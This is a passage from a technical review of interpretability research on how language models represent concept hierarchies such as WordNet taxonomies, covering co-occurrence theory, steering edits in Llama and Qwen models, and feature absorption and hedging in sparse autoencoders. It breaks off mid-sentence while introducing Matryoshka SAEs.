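Nobody gave Gemma a taxonomy, so any part of WordNet's structure that appears in its unembedding vectors must come from its training text. Nava and Wyart argue that words close together in WordNet need only appear near one another more often in text, with this tendency weakening as their distance in WordNet grows. They derive from this that the main axes of a set of word vectors will separate plants from animals first, then birds from fish. A hierarchy that arises this way is a by-product of how people write, and the model may or may not use it to answer questions. Researchers can test this by editing the model's activations and checking whether its answers change, but results so far are mixed.

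### A hierarchy from word counts

The theory starts from a measure of how often two words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding the two words together, and $P_iP_j$ is what it would be if the words occurred independently. $M$ is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts and 2/3 for words that do so twice as often, and it always lies between −2 and 2. Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a vector based on the words around it. Earlier mathematical work had shown that the dot product of two words' word2vec vectors approximates their $M$, so patterns in $M$ also appear in the vectors.

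Nava and Wyart counted pairs of words that appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia. On average, $M$ falls roughly exponentially with $d$, the number of WordNet links between two words, and their fitted curve is $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$.

| Links apart | $f(d)$ | Times more often than chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 1.967 | about 120 |
| 1 | 0.572 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.166 | 1.18 |
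| 3 | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 1.01 |

The effect is slight beyond two links, but it is enough. Suppose a tree of seven words has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal", and every pair of words has exactly the $M$ that the curve gives for the distance between them.

The principal components of the seven word vectors are the axes along which they spread most, and we can find them from the seven-by-seven table of $f$ values. Each component gives every word a number. If we replace each word's number with a weighted sum of all seven, using the $f$ values in its row of the table as weights, all seven numbers are multiplied by the same constant, called the component's eigenvalue. Components with larger eigenvalues account for more of the spread.

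The split between flowers and trees is the easy case. Give "flower" the number 1, "tree" −1 and every other word 0. The new value for "flower" is

$$f(0) - f(2) = 1.967 - 0.166 = 1.80,$$

and the new value for "tree" is −1.80. Every other word is equally far from "flower" and "tree", so the two contributions cancel and the word stays at 0. The eigenvalue is therefore 1.80, and the split between birds and fish has the same one.

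For the split between plants and animals, give "plant" the number 1, "flower" and "tree" some number $b$, the animal words the same numbers with a minus sign, and "organism" 0. The new values for "plant" and "flower" are

$$\text{plant: } f(0) - f(2) + 2b\,[f(1) - f(3)] = 1.801 + 1.047\,b,$$

$$\text{flower: } f(1) - f(3) + b\,[f(0) + f(2) - 2f(4)] = 0.524 + 2.105\,b.$$

Both must equal the old value times the same eigenvalue. This works for $b \approx 0.87$, which gives an eigenvalue of about 2.71. Only one component has a larger eigenvalue, about 3.47, and it doesn't divide the words because it gives all seven the same sign. The broadest split therefore comes before the finer ones.

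The broad split comes first because more words contribute to it. "Plant" and "animal" are two links apart, just as "flower" and "tree" are, and on their own they would also give 1.80. The rest of the 2.71 comes from the four words at the bottom of the hierarchy, which reinforce the same contrast. The theory produces this order without assuming that people care more about the difference between plants and animals.

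Nava and Wyart prove that this holds in any complete binary tree, in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two children. Adding a level below a split can never lower the split's eigenvalue. The proof works for any curve that stays positive and keeps falling, not just the exponential one.

### Does the prediction hold for real vectors?

WordNet is not a complete binary tree, so Nava and Wyart looked for small complete binary trees inside it. They kept nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary and paired each with one clear sense, which left 11,735 words. From these they sampled trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 under each of 21 starting concepts. For each tree, they measured how far the leading components of the real vectors span the same space as the predicted components. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a random guess would average $k/15$ for the first $k$ components.

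The word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors both scored well above two controls. One control reassigned vectors across the whole vocabulary. The other, stricter control kept each tree's 15 vectors and shuffled them among that tree's words. Whitening made little difference here, although it mattered a lot for the right angles in the previous section.

The Gemma result carries more weight than the word2vec result, because Gemma's training never involved a table of $M$ values. Nava and Wyart computed their word2vec vectors directly from the table of $M$ values to which they had fitted the curve, so that test mainly shows that the noise in individual word counts doesn't hide the average trend.

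The theory also accounts for the near-right angles that Park and colleagues found. Vectors built only from WordNet distances and the fitted curve have them too, and these angles differ slightly from 90 degrees even without noise. Unlike Park and colleagues' derivation, this one requires no assumptions about what the vectors do.

The theory leaves out words with several senses and names that take several tokens. The exact result also requires all branches at the same level to have the same shape, which is far from true of WordNet. Only 21 concepts had enough suitable descendants for a 15-word tree, though 144 had enough for a seven-word tree. The agreement was also much weaker for activations from the middle layers of both Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta.

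That last limit matters most because the middle layers are where a model combines a word with its context. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, give a reason to think that word counts explain less there. They put about 300 words into short prompts, including an instruction to think of the word's category, and compared the pattern of similarities among the words across models. The patterns in different models matched each other much better than they matched those from word2vec or GloVe, another method based on word counts. The match between models also weakened when Hu and colleagues shuffled words among the prompts. So models share some structure that depends on context and that counts of word pairs don't capture, but the comparison doesn't show whether this structure has anything to do with taxonomy.

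### Recovering a parent from the middle layers

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues looked for the hierarchy directly in the middle layers. They studied Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and 14B, using hierarchies of organisms, locations, people, organisations and research topics. Two of these hierarchies are not strict taxonomies. For example, Osaka is a part of Japan, not a kind of Japan.

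Each test shows the model five solved examples, then a multiple-choice question about the parent of an item such as Osaka. Sakata and colleagues kept only the links that the model answered correctly, so they were studying how a model represents links it can already identify.

The method has three steps.

1. They approximate the model's own computation from the child to the parent by a linear map, $R(s) = Ws + b$. In Llama 3.1 8B, $s$ is the activation at the last token of "Osaka" in layer 12, and the output stands for "Japan" in layer 21. The matrix $W$ records how much each number in the later activation changes when a number in the earlier one changes, averaged over eight examples.
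2. They run the map backwards from the parent, keeping only its strongest directions (160 out of 4,096 in this model).
3. They average the results for each parent and scale the average to length 1. The outcome, $v_{\text{Japan}}$, is a direction that the activations of places in Japan should share.

Sakata and colleagues fitted a separate map for each domain and each level. To check that a map generalises, they fitted it on some branches and tested it on others. For example, they fitted one on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa.

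*Accuracy* is the share of test items for which the correct parent's direction has the largest dot product with the child's activation. It measures whether someone could decode the parent from the activation. *Causality* measures whether the direction affects the output. To move an item from parent $c$ to parent $c'$, Sakata and colleagues change its activation $h$ at every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\lVert h \rVert\,(v_{c'} - v_c).$$

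The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the push and is 0.085 for Llama 3.1 8B. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one, and Causality is the share of edits that succeed. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five domains.

| Directions | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| From the linear map | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| From a linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.35 |
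| Average activation of the parent's children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Random, with the same length of push | n/a | 0.0014 |

The results with random directions show that a push of this size doesn't simply scramble the answer. The classifier did worse than the map even though its training data included some of the test items. Still, the standard for success is generous, because the new parent only has to overtake the old one, even if it loses to a third option. In a related experiment, which moved items between parents that share all their higher ancestors, the new parent became the model's top choice in 31% of cases, up from 1% before the edit.

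For "dolphin", the directions gave the correct order, Cetacea, but then the wrong class, fish instead of mammal. The test included only links that the model had answered correctly, so the model could correctly classify cetaceans as mammals even though this decoder matched its activations more closely to those for fish. The mismatch may be an error in the linear approximation, but it also matches how English speakers once classified whales, if Dupré is right.

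Sakata and colleagues report that the hierarchies of different domains have a similar shape, even though they occupy different parts of the activation space. They summarised each domain's directions by how the points join into clusters and loops at increasing scales. On this measure, the average distance between two domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and a baseline such as nouns from film reviews. However, this difference may partly reflect processing, because the domains' directions had gone through a linear map and been scaled to length 1, whereas the nouns' activations came straight from the model.

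### When decoding and steering come apart

A model can score high on Accuracy and low on Causality. These are the results for organisms, on a set of items that all four models had answered correctly:

| Model | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Decoding works slightly better on Qwen3 14B than on Llama 3.1 8B, but edits succeed less than a quarter as often. Editing also declined more than decoding when Sakata and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 8B's separate maps with one map for all domains and levels. Accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.66, while Causality fell from 0.56 to 0.36. Apparently, some signs of an item's parent are common to all domains, but the directions that change the answer are more specific.

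Qwen3 14B's score of 0.12 depends heavily on the prompt format. When Sakata and colleagues repeated the tests with simple sentences of the form "X is a Y" instead of multiple-choice questions, Causality rose for most models and domains. On Qwen3 14B's organisms, the score rose from 0.15 to 0.54 even for the crude directions made by averaging. Changing the prompt doesn't add or remove a taxonomy, so the low score must partly reflect the multiple-choice format. It doesn't by itself show that the model contains a biological taxonomy it hardly uses.

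### Changing one link in the chain

If a model uses a hierarchy of concepts, changing Tokyo's country from Japan to France should also change its continent from Asia to Europe, while changing its country to China should leave it in Asia. Sakata and colleagues tested this by editing only the direct parent and then asking separately about the country, the region and the continent. The success rates below are for 361 places in Llama 3.1 8B.

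| New country is in | Country changes | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same region | 0.42 | stays: 0.85 | stays: 0.85 |
| another region of the same continent | 0.32 | changes: 0.55 | stays: 0.85 |
| another continent | 0.30 | changes: 0.56 | changes: 0.63 |

The figures for "stays" are easy to overrate, because an edit that does nothing leaves every answer unchanged. The averaged directions were the worst at changing answers and the best at preserving them. Across all five domains, 1,400 of the 4,035 intended changes happened in this model. In 86% of the failures, the model kept its original top answer rather than switching to a wrong new one.

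The continent changes about twice as often as the country. The vector sense of hierarchy offers a simple explanation. If the direction for France is made up of a European part and a specifically French part, adding it shifts Tokyo toward Europe directly, and the European part may have more effect than the French one. The result is hard to reconcile with a model that works up the tree, first placing Tokyo in France and then deriving that it is in Europe. Sakata and colleagues say that their results don't show step-by-step propagation through the ancestors.

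Qwen3 14B looks quite different in the same experiment. When an organism's new order belonged to the same class, such as one order of mammals replacing another, edits changed the order for 82% of 50 organisms. When the new order belonged to a different class, edits changed the order for only 2% but the class for 80%. It is unclear why edits that move an organism to another class so rarely move it to another order within that class. Still, the changes in class show that the model is sensitive to some of its taxonomy, whatever its Causality score.

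### What a failed edit shows

High Accuracy shows that a linear decoder can read information about the parent from the activation, but not that later parts of the model depend on that information. A low Causality score doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the concept, because an edit may fail for unrelated reasons.

One possible reason is that the edit comes too late. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing only layers 1 to 10 gave a Causality of 0.40, but editing only layers 12 to 21 gave 0.04. The method reads the child's activation at layer 12, and by then the model has probably passed the relevant information on to other positions in the prompt. The information left at the child's position could still be read, but editing it would have little effect on the output.

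The direction may also be wrong for steering even though it is right for decoding. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the averages of two groups of activations differ by (1, 1). Within each group, the two numbers vary independently, with variance 9 for the first and 1 for the second. The best linear decoder points along (1/9, 1) because it gives less weight to the noisier first number. But an edit that moves a typical member of one group to where the other group lies must change both numbers equally.

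Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three language models with the concepts of truthfulness and sentiment. They compared a range of directions between the two extremes, adjusting the strength of each push so that all of them disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were either at the plain difference of averages or closer to it than the best decoding directions were.

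*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts a linear decoder to directions in which changing the activation strongly affects later layers. Median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Ordinary decoders evidently pick up much that has little influence on the output.

Neither of these works studied taxonomies. Sakata and colleagues' averaged directions usually steered worse than the ones from the linear map, which seems to point the other way, but they didn't compare the two methods at equal levels of disturbance. On Llama 3.1 8B, edits with averaged directions spoiled 6% of answers about other concepts, against 21% for the map, so the averaged push may have been weaker. The averages for France and Japan must have a lot in common because both are averages of place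 names, so the difference between them would be short.

When a hierarchy is easy to decode from a model's activations but editing it barely changes the output, we can conclude only that the activations contain the hierarchy and that this edit, in this place and with this prompt, had little effect on whatever produces the answer. To conclude that the model ignores its taxonomy, we would need edits to fail at several layers, in several directions and in more than one prompt format. An overseer who reads the hierarchy from the activations should be equally cautious about assuming that the model's answers depend on it.

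Another test is whether a model draws the inferences that a taxonomy supports. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four models about an invented property, so that the models couldn't have read the answer anywhere. For example, if dogs are daxable, are corgis daxable? The answer should be yes for members of the category and no for everything else. The researchers chose half of the non-members to be similar to the category. By their similarity measure, which comes from people's judgements, a bee is closer to the category "bird" than a penguin is.

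The models gave the correct answer for 79% to 90% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This is better evidence that models use category membership than any decoding result, because membership had to affect answers that the models hadn't seen. But the models were also more likely to extend the property to similar things, whether or not they belonged to the category. Rodriguez and colleagues then searched for the part of the activations that these answers causally depend on, and found that it reflected both taxonomy and similarity, with the two entangled.

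## Why do sparse dictionaries break up general concepts?

The decoders and edits in the previous section work only for concepts that a researcher has already chosen. An SAE doesn't need a list of concepts in advance, so it is useful for finding out which ones a model represents. But an SAE is trained to rebuild each activation from few latents, and representing a hierarchy takes more of them. An elephant is also a mammal and an animal, so a dictionary that kept all three concepts would need three active latents where one might be enough. Training therefore tends to break up the general concepts.

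### From one latent to several

One latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger dictionary trained on the same activations, a pattern called feature splitting. For example, a latent for "mathematics" may split into latents for "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Google's Gemma-2-2B. The dictionary had separate latents for tokens that begin with a lowercase l and tokens that begin with a capital L, rather than one latent for both.

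This kind of split does little harm, because both latents are easy to recognise and together they cover the general concept. Chanin and colleagues detect splits by training a linear classifier on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They score each classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of the tokens it picks out that begin with L) and recall (the share of all L tokens that it picks out). They count a split when adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one by less than 0.01.

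Splitting can go much further. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries of about 4,000 and 65,000 latents for the same model, each with 40 latents active per token. They took the small dictionary's latent for a letter and looked for latents in the large one that were active mostly on that latent's tokens. The median letter had 579 such latents, which together covered about three quarters of the original latent's tokens.

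A large dictionary can have a separate latent for each kind of animal, and each of these latents can include the direction that all animals share. If every kind had its own latent, the general "animal" latent would have nothing left to represent and could disappear. When only some kinds have their own, the "animal" latent remains but doesn't activate on those kinds, and these gaps are much easier to overlook than a missing latent.

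### Why "animal" falls silent on elephants

Let $a$ be the direction for "animal" and $e$ the direction for whatever distinguishes elephants from other animals. Both have length 1, and they are orthogonal. An elephant's activation is $a + e$, and for simplicity every other animal's activation is just $a$. As with the dog in the first section, a dictionary can rebuild the elephant from two latents or from one:

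$$a + e = 1\cdot a + 1\cdot e \qquad\text{or}\qquad a + e = \sqrt2\cdot\frac{a+e}{\sqrt2}.$$

The first way uses two latents with strengths that add up to 2. The second uses one merged latent with a strength of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The merged latent is cheaper both under a penalty on summed strengths (an L1 penalty) and under a penalty on the number of active latents. (Its direction has to have length 1, because otherwise an SAE could lower the L1 penalty simply by using longer directions and smaller strengths.)

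The dictionary still needs "animal" for all the other animals, but if "animal" were also active on elephants, the reconstruction would contain $a$ twice. The encoder can prevent this by measuring activations along $a - e$ instead of $a$:

$$(a-e)\cdot a = 1, \qquad (a-e)\cdot(a+e) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

"Animal" is now active on every animal except elephants. Its decoder direction is still exactly $a$, so someone who inspected only that direction would find nothing wrong.

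Chanin and colleagues prove that an SAE can reach this state gradually. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder measures "animal" along $a - \delta e$, and the elephant latent contributes $e + \delta a$. On an elephant, "animal" has strength $1-\delta$, the elephant latent supplies the missing $\delta a$, and the reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. If we scale the elephant latent's direction to length 1, the strengths add up to

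$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls from 2 to 1.62 at the halfway point and to 1.41 at the end. Every small step toward absorption therefore lowers the loss. The average saving is proportional to how often elephants occur. The proof covers only this one family of solutions, so it doesn't guarantee that training will end up there.

The argument also relies on elephants always being animals. If $e$ sometimes occurred without $a$, the merged latent would insert "animal" where it didn't belong. In a simulation with four known concepts, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent didn't fire on inputs containing the child. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent still fired on inputs with both, but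 its activation fell to 0.67, a form of soft absorption.

Many recent SAEs have no L1 penalty. A Top-K SAE keeps only the K strongest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. Absorption still helps, because it frees one of the K places for another latent, and a simulated SAE of a closely related type also learned to absorb. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a modified training method, traces both splitting and absorption to a common property of these designs' objectives, which enforce sparsity on each input separately without requiring a latent to behave consistently across inputs.

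### The first-letter experiments

To find absorption in a real model, researchers need a concept whose members they can list without dispute. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. Any concept specific to the word "short" falls strictly under "begins with S", and the model can identify a word's first letter. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples and then prompted it for the first letter of another word.

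They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. For every letter, they trained a linear classifier on the activations and picked the latent that best matched the classifier's direction. No SAE's latents identified letters as well as the classifiers did. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents were precise but missed many words, while in SAEs with many active latents per token, the letter latents missed few words but were also active on many wrong ones.

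Latent 6510 in layer 3 appeared to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the classifier's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's cosine. But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on other words, so it contributed a similar amount along the classifier's direction.

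The model depended on that contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6 points, while every other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from latent 1085 before repeating the test. So the model represented the first letter of "short" and used it, even though the latent that seemed to stand for that letter was inactive.

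Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a measure:

1. Find the latent, or the group of split latents, that best identifies a letter.
2. Collect the words on which all of these are silent although the linear classifier gets the letter right.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's answer.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the most important latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the classifier's direction and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

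The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the classifier gets right. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption.

The measure is probably an underestimate. It doesn't count parents that weaken without turning off completely, or words for which several latents jointly represent the first letter. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, probably because the model has already copied the letter to another position, which is also why late edits failed in the previous section.

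### Wider, sparser, worse

Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement on 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with a version that doesn't require editing the model. In Top-K SAEs with 65,000 latents, 22% to 32% of a letter's correctly classified tokens were absorbed when 20 to 40 latents were active at a time. In every Top-K SAE with at least 160 active latents, the rate was at most 2.4%.

Denser dictionaries are a possible remedy, but they have a drawback. The following figures, averaged over the 26 letters, show it for four of the Top-K SAEs. The parent is the dictionary's latent (or group of latents) for a letter, and a child is any other latent with at least half of its tokens in that letter.

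| Latents in dictionary | Active per token | Parent active when a child is | Tokens with only a child active | Precision of the main parent latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 65% | 2% | 0.58 |
| 65,000 | 40 | 41% | 35% | 0.80 |
| 65,000 | 160 | 91% | 4% | 0.42 |
| 65,000 | 640 | 99% | 0% | 0.16 |

With 640 active latents, the parent almost never misses a case, but only because it is no longer specific to one letter. It is active on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters. So the same model can seem to have a broken hierarchy, a good one or hardly any, depending on the number of active latents the researcher chose before training. A study that reports a hierarchy in the activation sense should report this number too.

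In the 65,000-latent dictionary with 40 active latents, about 79 latents absorbed parts of a typical letter, and the top 26 accounted for half the absorbed tokens. So if someone noticed that "begins with S" missed "short" and added latent 1085 to their detector, they would fix very little.

Zhang and colleagues also question whether the absorbing latents are really children. In one small dictionary, the latent for tokens beginning with S missed 682 test tokens. A single latent for the letters "st" absorbed 306 of these, but it was also active on tokens such as "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens that activated it began with S. Zhang and colleagues count a latent as lying inside its parent if at least 70% of its tokens also activate the parent. None of the 7,067 absorbing latents across 31 SAEs met this standard.

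That result is partly automatic, since a latent counts as absorbing only if it is active where the parent is inactive. A more informative finding is that about half of the tokens that activated absorbing latents didn't start with the letter. This contradicts the elephant argument's assumption that the child never occurs without the parent. The argument explains the pressure toward absorption, but in many real cases two concepts overlap, and the SAE keeps the more specific one where they do.

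Words that share a first letter don't form a taxonomy in the usual sense. Zhang and colleagues also tested lists of words such as weekdays and months, which had latents of their own. The narrower latent lay outside the broader one in 60% of the pairings of such a list with a broader group such as "time", compared with 13% for random subsets of the broader group. Hierarchies of meaning therefore break up as well, although this test doesn't show how much of the breakup is due to absorption.

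Small differences between dictionaries on such measures may not mean much. The absorption rate is part of SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that two of SAEBench's other measures should be dropped, and that the rest were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. The gap between 35% and 4% in the table is surely large enough to be meaningful despite these problems.

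### Narrow dictionaries hedge

Using a narrower dictionary to avoid absorption can create another problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes concepts that tend to occur together.

Suppose a dictionary has only one latent to represent both animals and elephants. Ordinary animals, with activation $a$, make up 30% of inputs, elephants, with activation $a + e$, make up 10%, and the rest are zero. If the latent points along $a$, it misses $e$ on every elephant, and the average squared error is 0.10. If it points along $a + 0.30\,e$ instead, it reconstructs ordinary animals slightly worse but elephants better, and the error falls to about 0.07. The best single latent therefore mixes some of $e$ into the general animal direction, which the paper calls feature hedging.

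Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, so changing the sparsity penalty doesn't remove it in this case. Any correlation between concepts is enough to cause it, even without a hierarchy. If two concepts are negatively correlated, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other. Hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas absorption makes the parent latent's encoder differ from its decoder.

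To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and trained it further. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts of the new latents' concepts that they had included. The researchers compared the change in the old latents with the change in a copy trained for just as long without the additions, and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. They tested dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents and found hedging in all of them, though it was much worse in those with 4,096 or fewer.

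In one case, a single added latent came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. It had apparently been representing part of the more specific concept of style sheets as well as its own.

Changing an SAE's width therefore reduces one fault but worsens the other. This tradeoff also limits the Matryoshka SAE, one proposed remedy, because its innermost parts are in effect very narrow dictionaries.

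### When children collapse into the parent

In absorption, a child takes over its parent's direction. A dictionary can also do the opposite, keeping the parent's direction and dropping whatever distinguishes the children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive in *HiPACE* when training should favor this. They call it absorption too, but "parent coding" is a clearer name here because the parent stays active and the children are lost.

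Their model has a parent direction $v$, say for "fruit", and directions $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_K$ for what distinguishes apples, bananas, pears and so on. All have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. Each child has the vector $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. Each child is present independently with the same probability. When $k$ children are present at once, forming a set $S$, their vectors add up to

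$$x = k\,v + \alpha\sum_{i\in S} r_i.$$

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ for every active latent. A dictionary of children rebuilds $x$ exactly with $k$ latents and costs $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent uses one latent of strength $k$, loses all the $r_i$, and costs $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$. Parent coding is at least as cheap when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$, which means

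$$\lambda \;\ge\; \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$ and three fruits present, the threshold is $0.5 \times 3/2 = 0.75$:

| Price per active latent ($\lambda$) | Children only ($3\lambda$) | Parent only ($1.5 + \lambda$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.50 |

The threshold rises as the children differ more, and it falls as more of them are present together, because a single parent latent then replaces more child latents. Parent coding is never better when only one child is present, since it saves no latents and still loses the detail, whereas absorption needs only one child.

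The first test used synthetic activations, with 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$. In all 30, the value of $\lambda$ at which parent coding had the lower loss on half of the samples was within 5.3% of the prediction. This test compared the two calculated losses for each sample without training an SAE, so it confirms that one typical value of $k$ can stand in for a mixture of values but doesn't show what SAEs learn. When the researchers trained Top-K SAEs, the switch came within one step of the predicted number of active latents in 12 of 16 cases. The four exceptions were the largest families, where the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the differences.

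The tests on a real model used Pythia-160m, a small language model from EleutherAI, with public Top-K SAEs. A family was a WordNet noun and its single-token hyponyms. The researchers registered their measure and standard for success before looking at the results. They gave the model prompts containing one family member at a time and recorded the strongest latent. If the same latent was strongest for most of the family, they counted that as parent coding. Families with higher predicted thresholds should show less parent coding, and the standard for success was a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the two.

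The correlation was +0.41, so the prediction failed by the registered standard. The researchers traced the positive sign to family size, because in a smaller family one latent is more likely to be the strongest for a large share of members by chance. Correcting for this brought the correlation close to zero, so the result no longer counts against the theory, but it doesn't support it either. Two further runs, one on the larger Pythia-410m, gave +0.12 and +0.49. The test was also a poor match for the theory, which predicts no parent coding when only one child is present. The researchers used family size in place of $k$, which they acknowledge was a modelling choice.

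They then used 50 families to develop a different measure, which compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match the directions of its individual members. A larger gap in favour of the shared direction indicates more parent coding. They fixed the procedure before applying it to new families and controlled for family size throughout.

| Layer | Correlation, original 50 families | Correlation, new families | Number of new families |
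|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 | 75 |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 | 41 |

As a further control, they replaced each family's true members with members of other families. None of 500 shuffles produced correlations as strong as those for the new families, so the result depends on real WordNet groups. The effect was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3. For the two layers in the table, the researchers used different definitions of a family's shared direction, chosen because they had worked on the original families. When they used layer 6's definition at layer 11, the result was no better than for shuffled families.

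The new families make it unlikely that these correlations are flukes, but they are fairly modest evidence for the theory. With family size held constant, the predicted threshold varies only with $\alpha^2$, so the correlations show only that the dictionary favours the parent's direction less in families whose members differ more from one another. That is consistent with the theory but also with many others, and it doesn't test the factor $k/(k-1)$.

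The researchers also argue that hedging can't explain the result, because the encoder and decoder directions of the relevant latents at layer 6 are similar (median cosine 0.94). But according to *Feature Hedging*, hedging affects both directions alike, so their similarity doesn't rule out hedging.

Finally, *HiPACE* added family directions to the model's activations at layer 6. This raised the score of the parent word by a median of 0.0523 relative to alternatives. Reversing the direction lowered the score by 0.0474, and random directions did almost nothing. Adding a child's direction raised the score by the same amount as adding the family direction, so *HiPACE* reasonably concludes that the effect belongs to the family as a whole and not to a separate parent direction.

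### Telling the model from the dictionary

Absorption rates differ greatly between dictionaries trained on the same model, so the difference must come from the dictionaries. The result for "short" supports this, because the model used the letter S even though the S latent did not activate on that word. When a latent fails to activate on an example of a concept, that is therefore weak evidence that the model's own concept leaves the example out.

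Some gaps do come from the model, though. In Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found that many of the words their letter latents missed were not English. The latent for B, for example, missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". Where the linear classifier could still identify the letter, another latent had absorbed only 1 of 84 such verbs. The model represents their first letter weakly. In the most common type of case, the classifier was right on 97% of the tokens that a letter's latent covered but on only 36% of those the latent missed.

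A classifier trained directly on the activations is therefore a useful check. If the classifier detects the concept where the latent is inactive, and another active latent contributes the concept's direction, the dictionary is at fault. If the classifier also fails, the model itself may not represent the concept clearly on that input. The check requires labelled examples, so it works only for concepts that someone has already thought of.

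The training process can cause problems beyond those built into the objective. For two nested concepts, the dictionary that minimizes the objective provably consists of the parent and the merged direction, as the elephant example suggests. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, looked for such merging in synthetic activations built from 256 known concepts in 64 dimensions. None of the 200 SAEs trained under a fixed protocol or the 3,300 trained with a faster method had a latent that met the criterion for a merged pair, and none recovered all the concepts. The first 200 reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between the median concept and its closest latent was typically only 0.5 to 0.7.

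Those 200 SAEs had between a quarter and a half of their latents active at once, compared with 40 out of 65,000 in the dictionary with the most absorption in the table above. They were clearly not sparse, so the experiment isn't evidence against absorption in dictionaries that are. But it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations very accurately without finding the concepts that produced them, whether or not those concepts form a hierarchy.

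## Do dictionaries built as nests or trees learn better hierarchies?

An ordinary SAE's training does not distinguish general latents from specific ones, and it leads to absorption because one merged latent incurs a lower sparsity penalty than a parent plus a child. Since 2025, researchers have tried several redesigns. Some order the latents and train the early ones to reconstruct the input without the later ones. Others attach each child latent to a parent. Most of these designs reduce absorption with little loss in reconstruction quality, at least in their inventors' own tests. It is harder to establish that the linked pairs are really parents and children, and the tests of that are much weaker.

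### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from the Russian dolls that fit inside one another. Its latents have a fixed order. The researchers choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of increasing sizes, the largest being the whole dictionary. For each size $m$, the first $m$ latents have to rebuild the activation without help from the rest, and the loss adds up the errors:

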